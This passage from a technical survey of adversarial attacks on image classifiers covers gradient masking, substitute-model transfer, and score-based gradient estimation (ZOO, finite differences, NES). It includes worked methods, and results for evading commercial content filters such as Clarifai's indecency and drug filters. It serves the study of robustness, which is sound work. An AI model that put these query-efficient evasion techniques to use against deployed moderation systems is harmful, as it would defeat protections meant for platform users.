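Both networks with single-step training made more errors on examples from other networks than on those from their own gradients. An attacker without the networks' parameters therefore did better than a single-step attacker who had them. This is strong evidence of masking, since real robustness would not give the less informed attacker an advantage.

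The last column shows the results of an attack that uses half the allowed perturbation for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new position. It needs only one gradient, but it raised the error rate of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps achieved only 58.3%, so near the original image, a random step was more useful than a step along the network's gradient. The gradient's average size was larger than in the ordinary network, at 0.17 against 0.10, whereas it had vanished in the small networks that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013.

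Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the training examples on other, fixed networks, because training the network cannot weaken those examples. They tested this method with attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The worst of these attacks caused an error rate of 27.0% in Inception-ResNet v2, compared with 34.5% after single-step training. The method gave little protection against attackers who had the network's parameters, because they could still succeed with iterated steps.

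### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with PGD takes a lot of computation, so researchers kept trying to make single-step training work. *Fast is better than free* (2020) showed that it could work if each FGSM step began from a random point. But if the step was too large or the training schedule unsuitable, accuracy against PGD could suddenly fall to 0%, even on the training images. The paper calls this catastrophic overfitting. As a partial remedy, it suggests regularly measuring accuracy against PGD on a small batch of images during training and stopping when that accuracy collapses.

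The collapse is another case of gradient masking. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked a CIFAR-10 network as it trained on FGSM examples. Early in training, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts, but by the end PGD raised it far more because the loss had become sharply curved around the images.

A random start delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In CIFAR-10 experiments reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the collapse came at about the 70th pass through the training data instead of the 20th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that a random start helps because it makes the total change shorter on average, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. This would also explain why the benefit shrinks as the budget grows. At a budget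 of 16/255, FGSM training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy against PGD, while training with ten-step PGD reached 30.65%.

Single-step training can still fail badly. *SORA* (2026) tested N-FGSM, a 2022 method that adds noise before the gradient step, on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images. N-FGSM scored only 1.90% under attack, while the paper's own single-step method scored 35.54%. By design, neither method was tuned to the dataset, so N-FGSM might do better with tuning.

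### Adversarially trained classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually test robust classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that is much harder to withstand than FGSM. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), a defended mid-sized network has a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 86.4% on ordinary images, 60.4% under FGSM and about 48% under the strongest test.

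CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues that has 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255. This is a large improvement on the 45.8% of 2017, particularly since AutoAttack is the harder test. The page covers only three networks, so the current record may be higher. An attacker with full access can still make this 2023 network misclassify nearly three in ten small pictures, although there are only ten classes to choose from.

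Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026) classify 82% to 94% of unaltered images correctly, and 27% to 64% under AutoAttack. The drop in accuracy on unaltered images is substantial even compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

Gradient masking has also influenced the rules for comparing defences. The RobustBench leaderboard, which supplies the standard CIFAR-10 test, excludes classifiers that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each input. According to its documentation, such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

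### Attacking a copy of the target

An attacker who can only send queries has no gradient to mask or unmask. However, adversarial examples often transfer, so the attacker can calculate them on a substitute model instead. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues had trained a substitute on files labelled by the target, but they assumed that the attacker could collect suitable training data. Networks often need tens of thousands of training images, which an attacker may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to start with about a hundred:

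1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task and train it on the labelled pictures.
3. Make a new picture from each one in the set by shifting every pixel value slightly in a direction calculated from the copy.
4. Ask the target to label the new pictures, add them to the set and train the copy again. Repeat the last two steps several times.
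5. Run FGSM on the finished copy and send the altered images to the target.

The third step uses the copy's Jacobian, which is the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input. For a picture x, the attacker takes the row for the label that the target assigned, and calculates:

new picture = x + λ · sign(that row of the Jacobian)

With λ = 0.1, this shifts every pixel value by a tenth of its range. The copy's output changes quickly in the direction of each shift, so the target's labels for the new pictures help show where the target's decision boundaries are. Papernot and colleagues also tried training copies on random noise, but those copies learned nothing useful.

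The set doubles each round, so 100 seeds grow to 6,400 labelled pictures after six rounds. To save queries, the attacker can extend only a random selection of the pictures in later rounds.

The first target was a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks for its customers. The researchers uploaded MNIST, and MetaMind returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy without revealing its design. The researchers trained one copy starting from 150 MNIST test images, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made with it at ε = 0.3. They started a second copy from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and the rate was 78.72%. The second copy recognised only 67% of ordinary digits, so an attacker doesn't need an accurate copy to fool the target.

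They repeated the attack on MNIST classifiers trained and hosted by Amazon and Google. The table gives the share of FGSM examples that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3, for neural network and logistic regression copies.

| Queries | Amazon, network copy | Amazon, logistic copy | Google, network copy | Google, logistic copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with random selection | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
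| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's service returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers discarded the probabilities, so this is a label-only attack. It also needs few queries per image when the attacker has many images, because all the queries go into training the copy. The copies trained with 800 queries produced adversarial versions of 10,000 digits, which works out to less than a tenth of a query per digit.

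The conditions favoured the attacker, though. A budget of 0.3 allows each pixel to change by up to about 76 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, and the digits are simple. The Amazon and Google classifiers also got about 8% of unaltered digits wrong, and the misclassification rates include those errors.

A copy can also get around gradient masking, because it doesn't share the target's distorted gradient. Papernot and colleagues trained their own MNIST network on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. The network misclassified 10.1% of the FGSM examples made with its own gradient and 38.5% of those made with a copy's. When they trained the network with ε = 0.3, the copy's success rate fell to 1.3%. The test used only single-step examples, so it does not show that the second network would have resisted PGD.

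### When adversarial examples fail to transfer

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the two models and the data. The rate also depends on the attack method. Kurakin and colleagues took examples that had fooled one Inception network and tried them on others. Between 47% and 59% of FGSM examples transferred, compared with 30% to 46% of iterated ones. Of the iterated examples aimed at the least likely class, 9% to 15% transferred, counting any wrong label as a success. They suggested that iterated attacks fit one network's parameters too closely.

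This does not hold everywhere. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD examples from a separately trained copy reduced accuracy to 64.2%, slightly lower than the 67.0% with FGSM examples. When Mądry and colleagues used a copy with ordinary training instead, accuracy stayed at or above 85.6% under both attacks, compared with 87.3% on unaltered images. An attacker's copy may therefore help little if the target had adversarial training and the copy did not.

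Targeted attacks transfer much less often than untargeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs. Untargeted examples made from one network with a slower optimisation method fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time. Single gradient steps usually failed to produce the chosen label even on the network that had supplied the gradient.

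Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with the 2014 theory that examples transfer because networks learn nearly the same linear function. But the networks' boundaries around an image did line up well. This helps to explain why a change that takes an image out of its correct class on one network often does so on another, though the wrong class it lands in is much less predictable.

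Attacking several networks at once improved the results. Examples made to fool four of the networks produced the chosen label on the fifth between 11% and 46% of the time. The researchers then sent targeted examples to Clarifai, whose model and training data they did not know. Clarifai gave a label close to the intended one to 18% of the examples made on four networks and 2% of those made on a single network. It gave labels unrelated to the true content to 76% of the four-network examples and 57% of the single-network ones. Clarifai used a different set of labels, so the researchers judged the matches themselves. The changes to the images were large, averaging about 30 of 255 steps per pixel value for the examples made on four networks.

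The substitute attack did worse in a later test. *ZOO* (2017), which introduced a rival attack, gave the copy the same design as the target and started with 150 seed images. Even with a budget of 0.4, FGSM examples from the copy fooled an MNIST network only 40.6% of the time and produced a chosen wrong label 7.48% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 76.1% and 11.48%. The substitute attack had reached 84% on MetaMind, which suggests that its success depends heavily on the target.

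The paper also describes the method as impractical for a network as large as Inception v3, because the copy would have to be very large and would need a huge number of labelled images. The rival attack needs no copy because it estimates the gradient from the target's confidence scores.

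## Estimating the gradient from confidence scores pixel by pixel, 2017

An attacker who can read a classifier's confidence scores can estimate the input gradient without any training data by changing one pixel value at a time and recording how the scores change. In 2017 two research groups independently used this method to match the success rates of white-box attacks on small images. Its main drawback is that the number of queries grows with the number of pixels.

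### A slope from two queries

A finite difference estimates a slope from a function's values at two nearby points. Suppose the attacker wants to know how quickly a number f, calculated from the scores, changes with one pixel value x. The attacker sends one image with that value raised by a small amount h and another with it lowered by h, then calculates:

slope ≈ [f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

Taylor's theorem shows how accurate this is. Near x, a smooth function behaves like a sum of powers of h:

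f(x + h) = f(x) + h·f′ + h²·f″/2 + h³·f‴/6 + …

f(x − h) = f(x) − h·f′ + h²·f″/2 − h³·f‴/6 + …

Here f′ is the slope the attacker wants, f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, and f‴ is the rate at which f″ changes. Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(x) and the term with f″. Dividing the result by 2h leaves f′ plus an error of about h²·f‴/6. This error is of order h², written O(h²), so halving h cuts it to about a quarter.

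A one-sided difference, [f(x + h) − f(x)] / h, has an error of about h·f″/2, so halving h only halves the error. But it can reuse one query for f(x) across all pixels, so an image with n pixel values needs n + 1 queries instead of 2n.

The attacker can't make h as small as they like, because the difference between the two scores shrinks with h and is eventually lost when the computer or the service rounds off digits. The attack in *ZOO* used h = 0.0001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fortieth of one step in an 8-bit image. An ordinary image file can't store such a small change, so an attacker who can only upload files needs a larger h.

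### Logit differences from probabilities

The attacker also has to choose which number to measure. The most useful choice is a difference between logarithms of probabilities, because it equals a difference between logits. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives:

log pᵢ = zᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

The last term is unknown to the attacker, but it is the same for every class. Subtracting the line for class j from the line for class i therefore cancels it exactly:

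log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the log-probabilities are −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408. Each is 2.408 lower than its logit, so the gaps between successive values are still 1.

Logarithms matter most when the classifier is very confident. Suppose changing a pixel moves a two-class model's logit from 9.98 to 10.02. The probability of the likelier class stays at about 0.99995, rising by less than two parts in a million, but the difference between the two log-probabilities rises by 0.04. Well-trained networks often give nearly all the probability to one class, which is why *ZOO* describes the logarithm as essential.

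### The three-input classifier from scores alone

The classifier with weights (2, −3, 1) and input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) illustrates the procedure. This time the attacker doesn't know the weights and can only read the probability of the positive class, which is 0.6225 for the original input. Each of the three input values needs two queries, with h = 0.01. The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), which with two classes is the difference between the two log-probabilities.

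| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after raising it by 0.01 | 0.6271 | 0.6154 | 0.6248 |
| Probability after lowering it by 0.01 | 0.6177 | 0.6295 | 0.6201 |
| Slope of the probability | 0.470 | −0.705 | 0.235 |
| Log-odds after raising it | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Log-odds after lowering it | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Slope of the log-odds | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Direction of the FGSM step | − | + | − |

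For the first input, the slope of the probability is (0.6271 − 0.6177) / 0.02 = 0.47. A one-sided difference gives 0.4689 instead of the true 0.4700, an error about ninety times that of the two-sided estimate.

The log-odds of this model are a weighted sum of its inputs, so their slopes are the weights. The probability slopes are smaller by a constant factor but have the same signs, and FGSM uses only the signs. With ε = 0.1, the attacker therefore gets the same altered input as white-box FGSM, (0.4, 0.3, 0.0), after six queries.

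The network Inception v3 takes colour pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values, so estimating one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, at two queries per value. At the price Clarifai charged in 2018, that would have cost about $1,280, and an iterated attack with ten steps would have cost ten times as much.

### Coordinate descent in ZOO

*Prior Convictions* (2018) credits ZOO with the first black-box attack based on finite differences in this basic form. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means minimising a function by using its values without its derivatives. The attack adapts a white-box method by Carlini and Wagner and looks for the smallest change to an image that produces a wrong label:

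minimise (L2 length of the change)² + c × gap

For an untargeted attack, the gap compares the true class with its strongest rival:

gap = max(log p of the true class − highest log p of any other class, 0)

The gap is positive while the true class leads and becomes zero once another class catches up. For a targeted attack, it measures how far the chosen class is behind the leading one. The loss is a hinge loss, meaning that it falls to a fixed level and then stays flat. The attacker tries to lower this loss, unlike those in earlier sections. Carlini and Wagner had calculated the gap from logits, which only a white-box attacker can read, but log-probabilities give exactly the same value because the unknown constant cancels.

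Estimating a full gradient before every step would take too many queries, so the attack uses coordinate descent. In each iteration it picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries and changes only those values. Adam, an optimiser widely used to train networks, sets the size of each change. It keeps a running average of each pixel's slope and another of the squared slope, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a pixel's slope stays steady, the result is close to +1 or −1, and Adam moves the pixel by a fixed amount, much as FGSM does.

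The researchers also tried Newton's method, which adjusts each step for the curvature of the loss. The curvature estimate is almost free, because it reuses the two queries for each pixel and needs only one more for the unchanged image:

curvature ≈ [f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)] / h²

Even so, Adam was usually faster and produced smaller changes.

Three further techniques made the attack workable on large pictures:

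- **A smaller attack space.** The attack optimises a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours and enlarges it to the size of the picture before adding it. This reduces the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072.
- **Hierarchical enlargement.** A coarse pattern may not be able to fool the classifier. When progress slows, the attack enlarges the pattern to 64 by 64 pixels and later to 128 by 128, and continues from there.
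- **Importance sampling.** With the larger patterns, the attack more often picks pixels from regions where it has already made large changes. These tend to lie near the main object.

### Results on digits and photographs

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO did almost as well as the white-box attack it imitates. The untargeted tests used 200 images from each dataset. The targeted tests used 100 images, each with all nine other classes as targets.

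| Test | White-box success | ZOO success | White-box L2 change | ZOO L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 0.380 | 0.399 |

These results required many queries. On MNIST the attack tried up to nine values of c per image, and ran for up to 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries, for each value. This mattered little to researchers running the target on their own computer, where an untargeted attack on a digit took 1.38 minutes on average. On a paid service, a single run of 768,000 queries would have cost more than $1,800 at Clarifai's price.

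For ImageNet, the researchers attacked Inception v3 with 150 photographs and a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels. They fixed c at 10 and stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient would have taken. The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, compared with 100% for the white-box attack, and its changes were on average about three times as large.

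One photograph that had resisted the untargeted attack showed a bagel, which Inception v3 recognised with 97.0% confidence. The researchers chose it for a harder test, which was to make the network label it "grand piano", a class it initially gave a probability of 0.0006%. They allowed 20,000 iterations, which took about 260 minutes, and enlarged the pattern at iterations 2,000 and 10,000. The label first changed at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

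The final picture still looked like a bagel, and the classifier's most likely class was "grand piano", with a probability of only slightly over 0.6%. The probability of "bagel" had dropped to about the same level, and almost all of the probability was spread over the other 998 classes. A service that rejects uncertain predictions would have rejected this one. Confidence was low because the hinge loss does not fall any further once the chosen class leads. An attacker who wanted a confident error could require a larger lead, but this would probably take more queries and a larger change to the picture.

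The researchers repeated the bagel attack with one technique removed at a time. The attack failed without hierarchical enlargement. Without importance sampling, it first succeeded at iteration 17,403, about 2,200 iterations later than with every technique in place. These comparisons use a single picture, so they show only roughly how much each technique contributes.

### Estimated gradients inside FGSM

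Whereas ZOO searches for the smallest change that works, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, fixed the perturbation budget and put the estimated gradient straight into FGSM. They published a revised version as *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*. The attack takes the step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(estimated gradient of [log p of the strongest rival − log p of the true class])

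The untargeted version of this attack needs only the scores of the two most likely classes, so a service that returns just its top scores would still be vulnerable. The iterative version estimates a new gradient at each step, following the white-box attack by Kurakin and colleagues.

To reduce the number of queries, Bhagoji and colleagues measured the slopes of many pixels together. In random grouping, the attacker splits the pixel values into random groups of k, shifts all the values in a group by h at once, and gives each of them the group's average slope:

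slope for each member ≈ [f(group raised by h) − f(group lowered by h)] / 2hk

With groups of eight, an MNIST digit of 784 pixels needs 196 queries instead of 1,568, but grouping can give some pixels the wrong sign. If the attacker of the three-input classifier grouped the first two inputs, their average log-odds slope would be (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5, and the attacker would raise both. Raising the first input is a mistake, so the logit would fall only from 0.5 to 0.3, not enough to change the label. Grouping the first and third inputs would do no harm, because their slopes have the same sign.

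Grouping reduces the strength of the attack by less than it reduces the number of queries. If the slopes within a group of size k are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, a grouped step achieves on average 1/√k of the effect of a full FGSM step, under the linear approximation. Groups of eight therefore achieve 35% of the effect with an eighth of the queries.

The other method uses principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker measures the slope of the loss along each of the leading patterns, then adds up the patterns weighted by their slopes. This gives a better gradient estimate than random grouping if the loss depends mainly on those patterns, but the attacker needs a set of images similar to the training data.

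The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded, for one of the networks tested on each dataset. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The iterated attacks took 40 steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST queries | MNIST untargeted | MNIST targeted | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 untargeted | CIFAR-10 targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | None | Not given | 30.1% | None | Not given | 23.5% |
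| Estimated FGSM, every pixel value | 1,568 | 92.9% | 29.9% | 6,144 | 86.0% | 23.0% |
| Estimated FGSM, groups of eight | 196 | 61.5% | 15.9% | 768 | 66.8% | 19.0% |
| Estimated FGSM, principal components | 200 | 88.1% | 23.2% | 800 | 66.9% | 21.0% |
| White-box iterated FGSM | None | 100% | 99.6% | None | 100% | 100% |
| Estimated iterated FGSM, every pixel value | 62,720 | 100% | 99.7% | 61,440 | 100% | 100% |
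| Estimated iterated FGSM, groups of eight | 8,000 | 98.4% | 73.8% | 7,680 | 99.0% | 97.0% |

Bhagoji and colleagues give the untargeted results for white-box FGSM only as a plot, in which the curves for the true and the estimated gradient lie close together. Hiding the parameters therefore gave these networks almost no protection against an attacker who could make two queries per pixel value. With groups of eight, the iterated attack used an eighth of the queries and still succeeded on nearly every image when any wrong class would do. This is probably in part because new random groups at each step produce different errors, which partly cancel.

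The choice of loss mattered a lot in untargeted attacks. With log-probability differences, one step on MNIST succeeded on 92.9% of the digits, and any h from 0.0001 to 0.01 worked about equally well. When Bhagoji and colleagues instead estimated the cross-entropy loss from the probability of the true class alone, one step succeeded on only 51.6%. Reaching even that rate required h = 1.0, the whole range from black to white, because smaller changes barely moved the probability. In targeted attacks, the two losses did equally well with a single step. A likely reason is that these attacks measure a probability close to zero, and computers store numbers close to zero much more finely than numbers close to one.

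Bhagoji and colleagues report in their paper that ZOO used 1.5 million queries per MNIST digit, but their supplement gives 770,000. By either figure, their iterated attack with groups of eight used about a hundredth as many. The comparison slightly favours their attack, because ZOO keeps trying to shrink the change after it has found a wrong label. ZOO's average L2 change on the digits was 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the grouped attack.

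A budget of 0.3 makes MNIST an easy test. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no queries or gradients and shifts every pixel of a digit by 0.3 toward the average image of another class. It fooled one network on 44.8% of digits and another on 81.5%. Iterated examples transferred from a single other network fooled the MNIST target 89.8% of the time, but produced a chosen label only 54.5% of the time. The scores were therefore most valuable for targeted attacks, where the estimated gradient succeeded 99.7% of the time. They also help an attacker who has no training data, since the transfer attacks relied on networks trained on suitable images.

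### The test on Clarifai

Bhagoji and colleagues also attacked two image filters that Clarifai ran as a public service, without knowing their design or training data. The filter for indecent images had two classes, so the attacker could calculate log-odds as in the three-input example.

The researchers collected 30 indecent pictures from the internet, 21 of which the filter flagged before any attack. They ran the iterated attack on those 21 with a budget of 16/255, five steps and random groups of 10,000 pixel values. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, which makes 20 groups, so five steps at two queries per group take 200 queries. They set h to one full step of the 8-bit scale, which is large enough to be stored in an image file.

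With these settings, the filter accepted 16 of the 21 pictures. The researchers then retried the five failures with smaller groups and more steps, and four succeeded. They report an overall success rate of 95.2% (20 of 21), with an average of 228 queries per successful attack.

The sample is too small to support a precise success rate. The 76.2% from the first round is the fairer estimate of how well one fixed method works, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 92%. The 95.2% includes attacks that the researchers adjusted after seeing which pictures had failed. A real attacker could make the same adjustments, so the figure is still evidence of what a persistent attacker might achieve. Five examples in the supplement needed between 810 and 1,600 queries each, many more than the average.

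Clarifai's other filter screened images for drugs, gore and similar content. It labelled a photograph of a white drug and a syringe "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After an attack that used 197 queries and changed each pixel value by at most 16/255, the filter labelled the picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67, although a person could still easily see the drug.

It is surprising that such crude estimates worked. With 10,000 values in a group, the averages retain little of the true gradient, and by the square-root rule a step would have about 1% of the full effect. The rule is only approximate here because neighbouring pixels don't have independent slopes, but the result suggests that these filters were easy to fool at this budget. It is weaker evidence of how many queries a harder target would need.

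### Adversarially trained targets

Bhagoji and colleagues then attacked adversarially trained networks. One group had trained on FGSM examples, a second on FGSM examples from several networks (the method of Tramèr and colleagues), and a third on iterated examples, as Mądry and colleagues recommend. The table gives untargeted success rates at the same budgets as before.

| Dataset and training examples | White-box FGSM | Estimated FGSM | White-box iterated | Estimated iterated | Estimated iterated, groups of eight |
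|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 2.9% | 2.8% | 78.5% | 76.5% | 27.5% |
| MNIST, FGSM from several networks | 6.2% | 6.2% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 32.0% |
| MNIST, iterated | 7.3% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 8.9% | 8.5% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM from several networks | 13.3% | 12.2% | 100% | 100% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-10, iterated | 50.4% | 47.5% | 57.3% | 54.6% | 42.4% |

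Estimated gradients gave almost the same results as true ones in every row. A defence therefore works about as well against this kind of black-box attack as it does against white-box attacks. Training on iterated examples worked well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the success rate of the strongest attack to 57.3%, but the network classified only 79.1% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 92.4% without adversarial training. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that the network may have been too small for this training.

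On MNIST, the attacks that used fewer queries were much less effective against adversarially trained networks. The attack that estimated the gradient over groups of eight pixels succeeded on 98.4% of digits when the network had no defence, but on only 27.5% after FGSM training. The attack that used principal components succeeded on 50.7% after the same training, with about the same number of queries. A defence can thus considerably increase the number of queries a black-box attack needs, even if an attacker who can make more queries would still succeed.

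The low success rates of single-step attacks after FGSM training are another case of gradient masking, which distorts the slope at the point where a finite difference measures it. On the CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM examples, the most successful single-step attack used examples transferred from a separately trained network. Randomly changing the input slightly before measuring the slope also helped, as it had for Tramèr and colleagues, and raised the success rate of estimated FGSM on the MNIST network from 2.8% to 32.2%.

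### Pixel-by-pixel estimates after 2018

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) argued in *AutoZOOM*, a paper that shares four authors with ZOO, that an attack which wastes queries can make a model look more robust than it is. For example, a company might conclude from ZOO that limiting each user to 100,000 queries would keep its classifier safe. Their attack measured slopes along random directions and within a smaller attack space, which reduced the average number of queries by at least 93% compared with ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

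The hinge loss on log-probabilities has remained in wider use than the coordinate search. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes it as widely used in score-based attacks. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (Rando, Molinari and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss to compare ways of choosing directions on an MNIST classifier.

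Measuring every coordinate is also more reliable than using random directions when the attacker can make many queries. Some optimisation methods are guaranteed to converge only if each gradient estimate is accurate enough. According to Rando and colleagues, one measurement along each of the n coordinates meets that condition, whereas independent random directions meet it only when there are more than n of them. The random directions partly overlap, which adds to the error. No comparable guarantee exists for fewer than n directions, which is the case that matters most to an attacker with a large image.

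Finite differences on scores have also been used in defence. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) examines audits that check whether a picture was in a model's training data. Slightly altering a picture can make such an audit wrongly identify it as a training image. The paper's detector recognises these altered pictures by the size of the input gradient. It scored 0.911 with true gradients and about 0.82 with gradients estimated from confidence scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

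Estimating the gradient pixel by pixel still takes too many queries for large inputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), a paper on attacking programs that read text from images, calls two queries per pixel value prohibitive for a full-resolution document. An A4 page scanned in grey at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, so each step would take more than 17 million queries. The paper's attack instead shifts all the pixels at once along a few random directions, so the number of queries per step doesn't depend on the size of the page.

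## Estimating the gradient from random directions, 2018

Measuring how each pixel value separately affects the scores takes two queries per value. In 2018 several groups instead shifted every pixel value at once along a random direction. A few dozen such measurements give a very inaccurate estimate of the gradient, but attacks that use it can succeed with thousands of queries where ZOO needed millions.

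### One measurement for every pixel

A random direction u is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value. The attacker sends the images x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small number, and calculates the slope along u:

slope along u ≈ [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ

Under the linear approximation, the slope along a random direction u equals g₁u₁ + g₂u₂ + … + g_d·u_d, where g is the gradient and d is the number of pixel values. The attacker multiplies the slope by u to get a rough estimate of the whole gradient, then averages the estimates from several directions.

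The estimate is right on average if the entries of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate for pixel i contains the term gᵢuᵢ², which averages gᵢ. Every other term contains a product of two independent entries, which averages zero.

Suppose the attacker of the three-input classifier measures the log-odds along two directions.

| | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
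| First direction | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| First direction times its slope (−2.2) | −1.10 | −2.20 | 0.44 |
| Second direction | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| Second direction times its slope (3.9) | 4.68 | −1.56 | 1.17 |
| Average of the two estimates | 1.79 | −1.88 | 0.81 |
| True slope | 2 | −3 | 1 |

The first estimate has the wrong sign for the first input, but the average has all three signs right. The attacker can therefore take the same step as white-box FGSM after four queries instead of six. Many other pairs of directions would have given a wrong sign. The saving is trivial with three inputs but becomes important with hundreds of thousands.

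### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues took their estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that Wierstra and colleagues had developed for optimising functions without derivatives. NES considers the average of f over a cloud of random points around x:

F(x) = average of f(x + σu), with each entry of u drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1

This is a smoothed version of f. To find its gradient, we can ask what happens when the centre of the cloud moves. The value of f at any fixed point z stays the same, and only the probability of drawing z changes. That probability is proportional to exp(−|z − x|² / 2σ²), and the gradient of its logarithm with respect to x is (z − x) / σ², which equals u / σ. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so:

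gradient of F(x) = average of f(x + σu) · u / σ

The formula uses only values of f, which the attacker can read from the scores. In this form, though, it is extremely noisy. If f(x) is 0.6 and σ is 0.001, every term includes about 600u, which has nothing to do with the gradient and cancels only over a huge number of directions. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used opposed pairs. Since u and −u are equally likely, the average doesn't change if each direction is paired with its opposite:

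gradient of F(x) = average of [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] · u / 2σ

The unwanted part now cancels within each pair. The result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the smoothed function F. It is only approximately unbiased for the gradient of f, but the two gradients are nearly equal when f is smooth and σ is small.

The attack is targeted, so f is the probability of the chosen class. At each step the attacker estimates the gradient ĝ and takes a signed step of size η:

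xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(ĝₜ))

This is projected gradient descent with an estimated gradient in place of the true one. Against Inception v3, Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries (25 pairs) per step, with σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and a budget of 0.05. A typical query changes a pixel by about a quarter of one 8-bit step, so these settings suit a target that accepts unrounded pixel values.

### Why a rough estimate is enough

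The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. With q random directions in d dimensions, the expected cosine between the estimated and the true gradient is about:

cosine ≈ √(q / d)

This is because random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another and nearly equal in length. Averaging the estimates therefore recovers, up to a scale factor, the part of the gradient that lies in the span of the q directions. On average, this part accounts for q/d of the gradient's squared length, and the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is the square root of that fraction.

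For 25 pairs and the 268,203 pixel values of an Inception v3 picture, the cosine is √(25 / 268,203), or about 0.01, so the estimate is about 89.4 degrees from the true gradient. *QEBA* (2020), which describes a label-only attack, gives the same rule up to a constant and calculates a cosine of about 0.02 for 100 directions and 150,528 pixel values.

A cosine of 0.01 is useful because a full FGSM step has a large effect. In the earlier example of a linear model with 150,528 inputs and weights of absolute value 0.01, changing every input by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the logit by 15. With 25 pairs, the attacker gets only about 50.5% of the signs right, but this still shifts the logit by about 0.15, or 1% of the full effect.

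If the attacker had used the same 50 queries to measure 25 pixel values one at a time, all 25 signs would be right. But moving those 25 values by 0.01 would shift the logit by only 0.0025, and the attacker would have no information about the other pixels. Random directions let the attacker move every pixel after every estimate. This advantage shrinks as the number of measurements approaches the number of pixels, when measuring them one by one becomes more accurate.

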